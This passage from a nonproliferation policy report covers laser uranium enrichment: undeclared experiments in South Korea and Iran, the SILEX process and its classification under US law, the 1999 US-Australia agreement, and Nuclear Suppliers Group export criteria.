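Environmental sampling had already found evidence of other secret nuclear work in South Korea. In November 1997 the agency detected two particles containing plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. It treated the result with caution because the technique was relatively new in that setting. South Korea did not acknowledge until March 2004 that scientists there had separated plutonium in 1982. The delay of more than six years shows that environmental sampling does not always give quick answers.

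KAERI's laser result was also much better than South Korea's only other reported attempt at enrichment. Between 1979 and 1981, scientists tested a chemical process intended to reach 3% but achieved only 0.72%, which is barely distinguishable from natural uranium.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told its Board in September 2004 that South Korea's failure to report these activities was "a matter of serious concern". The Board agreed in a conclusion issued by its Canadian chair, Ingrid Hall, on 26 November (IAEA 2004), but did not refer the case to the Security Council. ElBaradei's report gives some grounds for leniency: the quantities were not significant, there was no indication that the experiments had continued, and South Korea had cooperated actively once it admitted them.

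### Iran: four suppliers and a half-delivered plant

Iran's laser programme lasted longest and relied most on foreign help. Between 1975 and 1998 Iran signed contracts with four foreign suppliers, covering atomic and molecular methods, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). The first two contracts achieved little, because some of the equipment never worked properly and some never arrived. The third provided two laboratories at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre and 50 kg of uranium metal, which Iran did not declare. Iranian scientists experimented there between 1993 and 2000. With help from the fourth supplier, Iran set up a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad, west of Tehran, and ran enrichment tests in December 2002 and January 2003.

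The contract for one of the Tehran laboratories required it to produce one milligram of uranium, enriched to 3%, within eight hours. Working continuously at that rate, a laboratory would need about 760,000 years to collect the uranium-235 in one significant quantity, and the product would still be only reactor-grade. The laboratory exceeded the required enrichment but produced only milligram quantities. The New Paradigms Forum's *From Rags to Enriches* notes that its highest average enrichment was 8% and its peak 13%, although the staff at first admitted to only about 3%.

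Enrichment at Lashkar Ab'ad was lower. Iran declared a level of 0.8%, which agrees with the agency's measurement of 0.99% within its margin of error of 0.24 percentage points. Accounts differ on the pilot plant's date and the amount of uranium used. Based on what Iran acknowledged in 2003, Iran Watch's *Lashkar Ab'ad* gives 2000 and 22 kg. The agency's later review gives 2002 and about 500 grams.

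Much of Iran's difficulty came from a lack of skills and parts. The laboratory in Tehran ran fairly well until 1994, when the foreign scientists completed their work. After that, according to Iran, constant technical problems prevented any successful separation, and a laboratory notebook that the agency examined tends to support this. The supplier for Lashkar Ab'ad could not get export licences for some of the equipment, and Iran had only limited success finding it elsewhere.

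Those missing licences may have mattered a lot. The contract called for enrichment of 3.5% to 7%, but the agency's experts believed that the system, as designed, could have produced HEU if the whole package had arrived. Iran answered that the equipment it received could have made HEU only in gram quantities, and its researchers said they had not understood the significance of the design when they ordered it. Either way, export licensing left Iran with a much weaker plant than it had agreed to buy. Licensing had not stopped the earlier supplier from delivering two working laboratories and the uranium to use in them.

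Iran's laser programme came to light because of its centrifuges. After public reports in 2002 of a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, the IAEA went to Iran to ask about enrichment in general. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, also made claims about laser work. In May 2003 Iran acknowledged a substantial laser programme but denied that it had anything to do with enriching uranium. The agency asked to see the site at Lashkar Ab'ad. Iran dismantled the equipment there that month and did not let inspectors in until August. They took environmental samples in early October. On 21 October, ten days before a deadline set by the IAEA Board, Iran admitted the enrichment experiments in a letter. It is unclear whether the samples or the deadline did more to prompt the admission.

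By then Iran had been using undeclared uranium in laser experiments for ten years. It had signed the first contract 28 years earlier.

Iran kept its centrifuge programme secret for about 18 years. It began the programme in 1985, obtained its first drawings from a clandestine supply network around 1987, and did not acknowledge the Natanz plants until February 2003. In 2004 Iran said that its centrifuges had not enriched uranium beyond 1.2%, a lower level than that reported for its lasers. But it had bought parts for 500 centrifuges, had nearly finished a linked group of 164, and planned a plant for more than 50,000. By June 2025 its centrifuges had produced more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, roughly ten significant quantities. The highest enrichment reached in a laboratory is evidently a poor guide to which method will matter.

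### Iran's laser work since 2004

In November 2004 the IAEA concluded that Iran's account of its atomic-method experiments was consistent with the available information. Iran said it had no plans to enrich uranium with lasers again. It kept working on lasers for other purposes, which the NPT allows, and the agency said it would monitor that work as a routine matter.

In February 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Iran could enrich uranium with lasers but did not intend to do so for the time being. This political boast is weak evidence of a working process, especially since he ordered centrifuge enrichment to 20% the same week. But the IAEA could not dismiss the claim, because Iran gave no substantive answer when the agency asked for details.

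In 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, cited satellite images of new construction at Lashkar Ab'ad and asked whether enrichment research had continued there. The images could not show whether it had, because a centre for industrial or military lasers might look the same from above. Iran allowed IAEA staff to make a technical visit in 2014. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it agreed to use only centrifuges in its enrichment research for a period of years, and it provisionally applied the Additional Protocol.

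Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. This mattered particularly for lasers because a laser workshop with no declared uranium falls largely outside ordinary inspections. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and Iran sharply restricted inspectors' access. The IAEA could no longer verify the stock of uranium enriched by centrifuges, let alone rule out small experiments elsewhere. The Board and the Security Council were still considering Iran's safeguards obligations on 27 February 2026, the date of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

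The agency can therefore say quite a lot about Iran's laser work up to 2003 but very little about any since 2021. No public evidence shows that Iran has resumed laser enrichment, but the agency has so little access that the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

### Easy to miss, but far from a weapon

Small laser experiments can escape notice for years. Routine inspection of declared nuclear material did not expose any of the three programmes. Iraq's came to light through information from other governments, South Korea's through a declaration that its new protocol required, and Iran's through an investigation that had started with centrifuges. The protocol, which did not exist when Iraq and Iran began their programmes, seems to have been important in exposing South Korea's.

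Inspectors at the time probably missed the laser work more because they could see so little outside declared sites than because of any special property of lasers. Iraq also concealed its much larger electromagnetic programme until 1991, and Iran concealed its centrifuges for longer than its uranium experiments with lasers. The laser work that went unnoticed consisted of laboratory work and one failed pilot plant. A facility that could supply a weapon would have to process far more uranium.

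None of the three programmes is known to have come close to that. Iraq could not show that it had enriched any uranium with lasers, and the best results in South Korea and Iran were measured in milligrams. We should treat this record with some caution because it includes only the programmes that were found, and a successful one might have been better protected. But the choices that Iraq and Iran made are consistent with this record. Both broke their safeguards agreements to pursue enriched uranium and tried lasers, but put most of their effort into other methods.

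The cases also give more reason than the American history did to think that export controls can work, at least against countries that have to import their equipment. Iraq and Iran struggled to buy what they needed. South Korea, which had skilled engineers and its own makers of laser components, reached by far the highest enrichment of the three.

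## 1988 to 2006: SILEX and the classification of a private invention

When USEC suspended AVLIS in June 1999, it had been paying for another laser process, SILEX, for more than two years. SILEX came from a small company in Sydney and used UF6, which the fuel industry already handled, instead of uranium metal. American officials wanted to keep the details secret. But the US government had not invented the process, and most American secrecy rules apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

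### From a Sydney laboratory to USEC

Two scientists, Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve, invented the SILEX process in the 1990s at Lucas Heights, south of Sydney, according to Silex Systems' *SILEX Laser Isotope Separation Technology*. Their team first looked at separating the isotopes of chlorine, molybdenum, carbon, oxygen and silicon. It increasingly turned to uranium because uranium was the largest commercial market for isotopes.

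Some histories of SILEX start in 1988, but the Australian government's account starts in 1990, when Australian Nuclear Enterprises (later renamed Silex Systems) hired the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO), a government research body, to investigate a proof of concept. ANSTO gave that date in a written answer to a senator, the Australian Senate's *DEST Question No. E676_05*. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) dates the development of SILEX for uranium from 1992. The 1990 and 1992 dates could both be right, since the company was also working on other elements.

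The invention had some government help. ANSTO had run its own laser enrichment project, which Struve managed. Under agreements signed in 1994, ANSTO lent Struve to the company, leased it laboratory space and let it use some equipment. In 1998 the company bought the equipment, and Struve retired from ANSTO to join the company's staff.

ANSTO used to say on its website that its project had ended in 1994 "when the technology was sold to Silex Systems Limited". After a senator asked for the sale documents, ANSTO replied that it had corrected the statement. According to the Australian Senate's *DEST Question No. E369_05*, ANSTO had sold laboratory equipment to a company that was developing its own technology. One of the 1994 contracts also recorded that the company did not rely, in a legal sense, on ANSTO's earlier work. That probably settles who owned the invention, but Struve must have brought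 considerable experience with him.

Australia mines uranium but does not permit further processing, so any commercial plant would have to be abroad, and the company needed a foreign partner. The first American money for this private invention came in 1996 from USEC, which the US government still owned. USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop SILEX on the understanding that the plant would be in the United States.

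USEC put 7.5 million dollars into the evaluation and agreed to pay up to 18 million more as the company reached milestones, according to the Australian parliamentary committee report *Six Treaties Tabled on 7 March 2000*. Carts-Powell (2000) reported in *Laser-Based Uranium Enrichment Work Reaches Milestone, Gains Further Funding* that one payment of 2.5 million dollars fell due in February 2000. Even if USEC had paid the full amount, SILEX would have cost it about a quarter of what it spent on AVLIS after privatisation.

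### What outsiders think the process does

An Australian safeguards official told the committee in 2000 that SILEX passes uranium gas through a laser, which excites the isotopes selectively so that one can be collected. This description is accurate but applies equally to the older MLIS method, because it leaves out how SILEX separates the molecules after exciting them, which is secret.

Outside physicists think SILEX uses a process called condensation repression. The gas expands into a fast jet and cools. Warm molecules vibrate and rotate in many ways, which broadens the ranges of colour they absorb until the ranges for the two isotopes overlap. Cold molecules absorb narrower ranges, so a laser can excite mainly those that contain uranium-235.

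Cold molecules also tend to gather in loose clusters. The extra energy a molecule gains from absorbing laser light makes it less likely to stick to its neighbours. More of the uranium-235 stays in single molecules, while more of the uranium-238 ends up in heavier clusters. Single molecules drift away from the centre of the jet faster than clusters do, so the outer part of the jet becomes slightly richer in uranium-235 and the core slightly poorer. The operator collects the two parts separately.

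If this is right, SILEX avoids some of the problems of the earlier methods. The laser does not have to break a chemical bond, as in MLIS, or remove an electron, as in AVLIS. Both streams remain UF6 and can go on to another stage without chemical conversion. But the excitation is temporary, so an excited molecule has to move away before it loses its extra energy or passes it to a neighbour containing uranium-238. This is a version of the problem Hecht described, in which the isotopes mix again before anyone can collect them.

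The public record confirms that SILEX uses UF6 and that a laser excites one isotope more than the other, but the role of clustering is a well-grounded inference. Researchers in Switzerland described laser-assisted separation of this general kind in *Physical Review Letters* in 1984, using a gas that contained sulphur instead of uranium. The idea was therefore available before SILEX existed, but their work does not show that Goldsworthy and Struve used it.

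Much less is public about how the developers produce the light, arrange the equipment or collect the gas. The amount of enrichment from each pass is also uncertain. CSIS's *SILEX*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes it as modest, though possibly higher than a centrifuge's. With a modest gain, a plant would still have to repeat the process many times to reach high enrichments, so outsiders cannot work out its size or cost from the principle alone.

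### The agreement of 1999

The nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Australia signed in 1979 did not cover transfers of secret or sensitive enrichment technology, so USEC and Silex Systems could not freely share their results. American engineers who improved the process might have been unable to send their work back to Sydney. The two governments signed a separate agreement on SILEX on 28 October 1999, and the treaty database AustLII lists 24 May 2000 as the date it took effect.

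The *Agreement for Cooperation Between Australia and the United States of America* allows transfers of SILEX technology for peaceful purposes only. Neither country may use the technology, or any material made with it, for nuclear explosives or any military purpose. They may not use the technology to produce HEU unless both agree. The material must be under IAEA safeguards, and if the agency stops applying them, the two governments must arrange an equivalent.

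Clinton (1999) acknowledged in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer* that, under these terms, the United States could not use uranium from a SILEX plant in weapons, in naval reactors, or to help make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. The Department of Energy would have to ensure that another enrichment technology was available for military needs. The restriction was useful to Australia, which sells uranium abroad on condition that nobody uses it for military purposes.

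Within Australia, the agreement allows cooperation on research and development but not on an enrichment plant, which would require an amendment. The United States would treat that amendment as a new agreement and send it to Congress for review. Neither government may pass the technology to a third country without the other's consent.

LEU from an American SILEX plant can be exported more freely. The agreement permits shipments to Canada, Egypt, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the members of Euratom, the European nuclear community. Governments choose trusted partners based on what they know at the time, and a few months after the signing, scientists in South Korea secretly enriched uranium with their own lasers. Nothing suggests that SILEX helped them, and the list covered only fuel.

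If either country breaks the main conditions, the other can end the cooperation and demand the return of its technology, equipment and nuclear material, but it must pay fair market value for what it takes back. The agreement runs for 30 years, so it expires in 2030 unless the two governments extend it. The main restrictions continue after that for as long as the technology or material they cover remains in either country.

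### Controls on the Australian side

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office supervised the project under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987. Australia therefore had its own legal power over the company's work in Sydney and did not depend on American secrecy law. Clinton told Congress that Australia's restrictions on exporting such technology were similar to those of the United States.

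An annex to the agreement sets out the security rules. Anyone who sees Restricted Data needs a security clearance, granted after an investigation into their loyalty and trustworthiness. Staff must send secret documents in double wrapping, encrypt electronic copies and destroy papers they no longer need. Each government must immediately tell the other about any actual or possible loss of information it has received. Officials from each country can visit the other to check how it applies the rules.

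In 2000 the two governments were writing a joint guide to which parts of the project were classified, and at what level. Safeguards officials told the parliamentary committee that the guide and the companies' commercial interests made them highly confident that the sensitive parts would be well protected. They also warned that rejecting the agreement would cause Silex Systems substantial losses and end its research.

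The committee accepted these assurances and recommended the agreement. It received only one public submission, from a South Australian resident who opposed the uranium industry in general. The officials it heard from had helped to design the arrangement, and it apparently heard from no independent expert on laser enrichment, so its review was a fairly weak test of whether the controls would work.

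### Secret from its creation

The classification came more than a year and a half after the signing, but the governments had prepared for it. In letters exchanged on the day of the signing, they agreed that the new rules would also cover information Australia had already sent to the United States, if they later decided it was Restricted Data. On 26 June 2001 the Department of Energy announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified "certain elements of the SILEX process", but the notice did not identify them.

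Under the executive order that governs most American classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act's rule for Restricted Data is much wider. It covers all data on producing "special nuclear material", which includes uranium enriched in uranium-235, unless the government has removed the data from the category. The rule applies regardless of who had the idea or paid for the research.

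Lawyers and critics often call such information "born secret", because the law can cover it from the moment somebody creates it. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), a Secrecy News bulletin from the Federation of American Scientists, gave the example of a private citizen who sketches their own nuclear weapon design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim.

Although enrichment data is secret from its creation, the Secretary still had to make a decision under a procedure that the department adopted in the late 1990s, after public interest groups objected to classifying private work at all. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make such a decision, and they must do so personally and in writing. The department must also publish a notice, and the SILEX announcement was the first.

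The procedure clarifies an inventor's legal position and makes it harder for a junior official to misuse the power, but it does not narrow the power. The Department of Energy revised its classification rules in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), and the current Code of Federal Regulations still provides for classifying privately generated information.

Some accounts call SILEX the only known case in which the United States has used the Atomic Energy Act to classify a private invention. Secrecy News said only that it was the first such case in over twenty years. It called the decision a "highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech" and noted that critics had attacked such controls as unconstitutional.

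No court has settled the constitutional question. The closest case was in 1979, when the government won a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. The appeal ended without a ruling because the information appeared elsewhere.

SILEX did not test the law either, because the owners agreed to the classification. A department official described the process as "non-adversarial". The companies had good reasons to cooperate, since they needed government approval to build anything in the United States and official secrecy would help keep their work from competitors. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an inventor refused, or if an independent scientist worked out the same details and wanted to publish them.

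### USEC leaves and General Electric arrives

USEC withdrew on 30 April 2003. USEC (2003) acknowledged that SILEX could enrich uranium but said it was still at an early stage and faced "numerous technological hurdles". It considered the process unlikely to meet its needs and not a prudent investment for shareholders. The previous year, the company had decided to develop an advanced centrifuge, which it planned to deploy by the end of the decade. It missed that date, so its preference for centrifuges does not prove they were easier for USEC.

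The rights went back to Silex Systems, but the restrictions in the 1999 agreement made them difficult to sell. A buyer would also have needed security clearances to examine the classified parts of the technology. These constraints made another American partner the obvious choice.

General Electric (GE) announced an exclusive licence for SILEX on 22 May 2006, subject to government approval (GE 2006). On 4 October, it announced that it had the necessary US authorisations (GE 2006). Some histories date the licence to 2007, but GE's announcements show that the deal was in place in 2006.

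GE agreed to pay for development in phases, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *GE partners with laser enricher Silex*. It would first spend about three years on a test loop, engineering-scale equipment for measuring how well the process worked. GE expected to build the loop in the United States, most probably at its nuclear site in Wilmington, North Carolina. The partners obtained a licence for a full plant there in 2012 but never built it, and Silex Systems now owns 51% of the company developing the process.

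### What secrecy protects

The best case for classifying SILEX is that knowing the general principle is far from being able to build a working machine. CSIS similarly describes the physics of laser enrichment as well understood but the engineering details as tightly controlled. A team that knew only the principle would still have to find a combination of equipment and conditions that worked reliably, and might spend years on approaches the developers had already rejected.

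The decline of Iran's laser laboratory in Tehran after its foreign scientists left supports this. If SILEX depends on similar practical experience, keeping its details secret could delay a weapons programme considerably, even if everybody knows roughly how the process works.

But secrecy about the principle has probably not achieved much. Scientists outside the project have published models of condensation repression based on open literature. The physicist Ryan Snyder, for instance, published an assessment of the method in the journal *Science & Global Security* in 2016. Such models can be wrong about SILEX and still describe a process that would work, and a government that wants enriched uranium does not need to copy the Australian process exactly.

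Defenders of classification can reply that this is why officials refuse to discuss the models. Under the department's "no comment" rule, people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm whether secret information that has become public is accurate. If several models are in circulation, a foreign team has to find out for itself which is right, and one public correction from an official could save it a great deal of work. The rule also explains why a leak does not automatically make information unclassified.

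This is a reasonable argument, but the rule also prevents officials from publicly correcting a model that exaggerates how easily a state could build a secret plant, or confirming one that reveals a serious danger. Estimates of the size of such a plant, for example, depend partly on performance figures that outsiders have to guess. Secrecy can therefore leave the public too worried or not worried enough, and it is hard to tell which.

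Classification also prevents outsiders from checking the developer's claims. GE bought the rights only three years after USEC gave up on the technology. The process may have improved, or GE may have been more willing to take risks, but the public has no technical results to judge by. CSIS notes that independent verification of the claimed advantages remains limited. It also argues that many current debates rely on outdated analyses of earlier laser methods, and calls for a comprehensive public assessment of the proliferation risks.

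Supporters can point out that secret work can still be checked. The Secretary of State, in consultation with the Director of Central Intelligence, prepared a classified annex to the proliferation assessment of the 1999 agreement, and the US government gave it to Congress. An advantage of this process was that officials with security clearances could examine information that no independent physicist was allowed to see.

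However, the government that carried out this review was also asking Congress to approve the project. Its assessment may still be right, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether officials gave enough weight to the risks. A panel of cleared experts with no stake in SILEX could reduce this problem by publishing its conclusions without the sensitive details, much as the Energy Research Advisory Board's panel did for the earlier methods in 1980.

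The Australian officials were probably right that commercial interests help to protect the technology, because Silex Systems has every reason to stop a competitor from copying its equipment. But the company also needs investors and customers, so it has to tell people when the process is going well. Although classification can hide how SILEX works, a company that wants to sell enriched uranium cannot hide for long that its process works. Its announcements may contain no secret information, but other governments can learn from them that the method is worth trying.

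## How the export rules came to cover unproven enrichment methods

Classification protects the details of SILEX inside Australia and the United States, but the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) cover sales of finished plants and sales of lasers to foreign laboratories that want to develop their own process. When the first guidelines appeared in 1978, laser enrichment was a laboratory experiment, and NSG members have since had to write rules for it without knowing what a working plant would contain.

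### From the London meetings to the laser entries

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as a response to India, which in 1974 exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London in 1975 to discuss the conditions of nuclear trade, according to the group's history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). On 11 January 1978, fifteen governments wrote to the IAEA to say they would follow common guidelines.

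The guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978), included a Trigger List of items whose export requires IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The list covered equipment "especially designed or prepared" for separating uranium isotopes, whatever the method. Its examples came from diffusion, centrifuges and two processes that force gas round tight curves. It did not mention lasers, although Livermore and Los Alamos had both enriched uranium with them by then.

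The rule was not limited to its examples, and a note provided for treating other processes similarly. A purpose-built laser enrichment machine was therefore arguably controlled from the start, but licensing officers had no description to help them recognise one.

The 1978 guidelines also had rules on copying, which now look lenient. A supplier could transfer enrichment technology if the recipient accepted safeguards on any other plant of the same type. For at least 20 years, governments would presume that any such plant used the transferred technology. This gave inspectors grounds to visit copied plants but did little to prevent copying. The guidelines also defined "technology" as only technical data in physical form, which left out what engineers had learned on the job.

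The group was inactive from 1978 to 1991. Twenty-six governments issued a much longer Trigger List in July 1992. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1992) contains the list, which describes centrifuge and diffusion equipment in detail. It still had no entry for lasers, seven years after the United States had chosen AVLIS over an improved centrifuge.

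The laser entries followed later in the 1990s, and the model Additional Protocol of 1997 includes matching entries in its list of equipment exports that governments report to the IAEA. The members also extended the controls to knowledge. The revised guidelines in the IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995) cover technology directly associated with any item on the list, and the definition of technology now includes training, skills and working knowledge.

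The laser section of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) has 13 entries and divides the methods into those that use uranium vapour and those that use the vapour of a uranium compound. SILEX, which the section does not name, belongs to the second group because it uses laser light to excite UF6, a uranium compound.

Some of the entries reflect the older MLIS process. One covers equipment for turning a solid product back into UF6, which SILEX would not need if outsiders' clustering theory of how it works is correct. Other entries are broader, such as the one for devices that collect uranium exposed to laser light, which would cover a SILEX collector whether or not that theory is correct.

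### Ordinary goods and regular reviews

According to the group's history, an NPT member with a secret weapons programme had acquired industrial goods that were not on the Trigger List and used them to build items that were on it. That member appears to have been Iraq. In 1992 the group's members responded with a second set of guidelines and a Dual-Use List, which covers goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

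The members made two other changes at the same meeting. A state without nuclear weapons would have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it could buy anything on the Trigger List. Members would also tell each other when they refused to export a dual-use item, and would consult the government that had refused before approving the same kind of sale.

No list can name everything a weapons programme might use, so in 2004 the group adopted a catch-all rule. Under this rule, governments should require a licence even for unlisted goods if the buyer intends, or may intend, to use them in connection with nuclear explosives.

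The members reviewed both lists from 2010 to 2013 to update them for new technology, and agreed on 54 amendments. They then set up a permanent Technical Experts Group to advise on which entries to add, delete or revise, including entries for emerging technologies. The experts work only on questions sent by another body of members, the Consultative Group, so they cannot choose to re-examine laser enrichment themselves, even if a company announces a good result.

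Changes can also take a long time to reach national law. The group publishes them on its website after each annual meeting but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years. Each government chooses which publication to wait for. The IAEA published the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 together on 21 April 2026, according to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented at an NPT conference in New York that May. A government that waited for this edition would have applied a July 2023 decision nearly three years after it was made.

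The July 2025 change to the list concerned turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand, not lasers. There seems to be no public decision from 2026 on laser enrichment either. The group announces changes to its guidelines, so a major new rule would probably be known, but its discussions are confidential, and members may have raised the subject without agreeing on anything.

### Which states may buy an enrichment plant

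For more than thirty years, the main rule on selling enrichment plants was that suppliers should "exercise restraint". In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment equipment to any state that did not already have a working full-scale plant. Other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group objected to permanently dividing the world into states that could enrich uranium and states that could not. In June 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the group instead adopted criteria that any state could try to meet.

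Paragraph 6 of the NSG guidelines lists the criteria a buyer must meet. It must belong to the NPT and comply fully with it. It must not be the subject of an unresolved IAEA report of a serious safeguards breach, or of IAEA Board decisions calling on it to do more to show that its programme is peaceful. It must follow the guidelines itself and have reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls. It also needs an agreement with the supplying government that rules out nuclear explosives, keeps safeguards in place permanently and restricts resale. It must also commit to agreed standards of physical security and nuclear safety.

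The buyer must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Until the protocol is in force, the buyer may use a regional inspection arrangement that the IAEA Board has approved. This exception suits Argentina and Brazil, which run a joint inspection agency and had not signed the protocol when the group adopted the rule.

India, Israel and Pakistan cannot meet these criteria because they never joined the NPT. In 2008 the group allowed nuclear exports to India's civilian facilities, even though India does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. But those exports must satisfy the rest of the guidelines "as revised", so the exemption does not appear to extend to enrichment plants. Iran would not meet the criteria because of its unresolved safeguards obligations.

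South Korea is a more useful test of the criteria, because in 2000 it looked like a reliable customer while its scientists were secretly enriching uranium. If the criteria had existed then, the requirement for an Additional Protocol would have ruled South Korea out until February 2004, only six months before it admitted the experiments. That requirement is probably the most valuable of the criteria, because the others depend mostly on what a state has promised and what inspectors already know.

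Suppliers can refuse to sell a plant even to a state that meets the criteria, because they may also consider "any relevant factors" at their discretion. A government could refuse a sale because of tension in the buyer's region, for example. Suppliers should also encourage buyers to accept a plant with foreign or multinational participation instead of a purely national one.

### The 20% limit and the "black box"

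Under paragraph 7, suppliers selling an enrichment plant should seek a legally binding promise that nobody will modify or operate it to enrich uranium above 20%. They should also try to design the plant to prevent such enrichment "to the greatest extent practicable".

The current version is mostly stricter than the 1978 rule, which allowed higher enrichment if the supplying country consented and told the IAEA. The November 2007 edition (IAEA, 2007) still had that exception. The current version drops it and adds the point about design. But suppliers now only have to "seek" the promise, whereas in 1978 the recipient was supposed to agree to it.

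For most methods, a promise to limit enrichment matters more than the plant's design, because an operator can feed enriched product back into the machines to enrich it further. A good design can make this slower and easier for inspectors to notice, but is unlikely to make it impossible.

Under paragraph 7, suppliers should also avoid, as far as practicable, handing over enabling technology, which is the design and manufacturing knowledge that would let a recipient build another plant. The recipient should accept the equipment under conditions that do not allow it to replicate the plant. The industry calls this a "black box" arrangement because the customer may not examine the inside of the machines it operates. Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco and Orano own jointly, already supplies centrifuges to plants in France and the United States on these terms.

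In 1978 the group allowed technology exports and tried to keep track of any copies buyers made, but it now tries to prevent buyers from making copies at all.

### The dividing date of 31 December 2008

A supplier can provide enrichment equipment as a "black box", without revealing how it works, only if the equipment is finished. Partners who are still developing a process have to show each other how it works, so the guidelines treat new methods differently from established ones.

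The black box rule applies directly to any method shown by 31 December 2008 to be capable of enriching uranium "on a significant scale". The guidelines do not define "significant scale". Centrifuges and diffusion clearly qualify, since they had supplied the world's reactors for decades. AVLIS is arguable, because Livermore's pilot plant processed several thousand kilograms of uranium but never led to a commercial plant. SILEX almost certainly does not qualify, because General Electric was still in the first phase of developing it at the end of 2008.

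Companies and governments may jointly develop a method that missed the date. The black box rule then applies to any transfer of the resulting plants and equipment "no later than prior to the deployment of a prototype". So the date exempts SILEX only temporarily, giving developers a period of freer cooperation that ends when the technology starts to look usable.

Partners in a joint project may share enabling technology with each other even after the black box rule applies to everyone else. A project qualifies if it involves more than one country, or at least two companies incorporated in different countries. GLE appears to qualify because its owners are an Australian and a Canadian company. National law can be stricter, however. The 1999 agreement on SILEX forbids Australia and the United States from passing the technology to a third country without each other's consent, so Cameco's 49% share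 does not by itself give anyone in Canada access to the secret parts.

Suppliers may also propose a different arrangement for a new technology, as long as it gives equivalent protection and they consult the group. This could be useful if the black box does not work well for lasers.

The members are supposed to review the enrichment rules every five years to take account of changes in technology and commercial practice. Reviews were due in 2013, 2018 and 2023, and the next is due in 2028. The group's published history includes no result from any of the past reviews, and the July 2023 edition still has the 2008 date. The public cannot tell whether the members concluded that the rules were working or failed to agree on a change.

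### Is GLE's test loop a prototype?

SILEX may already have reached the point where the black box rule applies. The guidelines define a prototype as a system or facility operated "to generate technical information to confirm the technical potential or viability" of a process for separating uranium on a large scale. GLE has run large-scale demonstration tests in its test loop at Wilmington, North Carolina.

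On a plain reading, the test loop meets this definition, which depends on the purpose of the equipment. General Electric planned the loop to measure how well the process worked, and a demonstration test is an attempt to confirm that a process is viable. The loop itself does not have to be large, because "large-scale" describes the enrichment that the process might eventually do.

This is only an interpretation of the text, and neither the NSG nor the American government seems to have published a ruling. The developer could argue that a test loop is an experiment and that the prototype will be the first complete production unit. That argument is fairly persuasive for the early years, when engineers may have been studying parts of the process separately, but less so for tests meant to show that the process is ready for a commercial plant.

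Whether GLE's Wilmington test loop already counts as a prototype would make little difference to the sale of a full plant, which would come after the prototype either way. It would matter if GLE wanted to supply a second test loop to a research institute abroad. If the Wilmington loop is a prototype, the institute should receive its equipment as a black box, unless it is a partner in the project. If the Wilmington loop is not a prototype, GLE could explain far more about how the equipment works.

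### An imagined sale

Suppose GLE has run its Kentucky plant for some years and offers a similar one to a country with several power reactors and no enrichment industry. The country has no nuclear weapons and meets all the criteria in paragraph 6.

The Australian and American governments would both have to consent to the sale, so Australia could stop it even though the seller is American. The United States would probably also need a new agreement with the buyer, as it did with Australia, and Congress could review the terms.

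GLE would then apply for export licences. The NRC licenses exports of enrichment equipment under Part 110 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which has an appendix on laser plants. The Department of Energy controls the transfer of nuclear know-how under Part 810 of the same title, and transferring enrichment know-how to any destination needs the Secretary's specific approval. Neither agency could simply release Restricted Data, which has separate legal protection.

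Before the transfer began, the American government should consult the other NSG members about the transfer's non-proliferation terms. They could object, and a strong objection from a close ally might well end the sale. But the group does not decide on licences collectively, and its guidelines are not legally binding, so the American and Australian governments would make the final decision.

The buyer would promise not to enrich above 20%. It would need security arrangements at least as good as the supplier's, and the American government's consent before passing any of the equipment to another country. Both governments would consult the IAEA about the design before construction started, so that inspectors could have the access points and measuring equipment they needed. These are much easier to include in the plans than to add to a finished plant, especially one whose owner wants to keep parts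 of it secret.

GLE would deliver the plant as a black box, an arrangement that might be harder to maintain for a laser plant than for a centrifuge plant. A centrifuge can spin for years without anyone opening it, but lasers and their optics probably need more regular attention. GLE would therefore have to keep its own staff at the plant or let local staff learn a good deal about the equipment. The buyer's safety regulator would also want to know how the plant could fail. Suppliers should give regulators the information they need without revealing enabling technology, but for a new process that information may be hard to separate from the technology.

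The phrase "as far as practicable" leaves the supplier to judge how much secrecy is possible, and a supplier eager to make the sale might settle for less. For SILEX, American law would probably be a stronger barrier than the guidelines, since the relevant details are likely to be Restricted Data.

If the country joined GLE as a partner instead of buying a plant as a customer, the guidelines would allow the other partners to share enabling technology with it. The country would still have to meet the criteria, and the two governments would still have to consent, but the NSG's main protection against copying would no longer apply.

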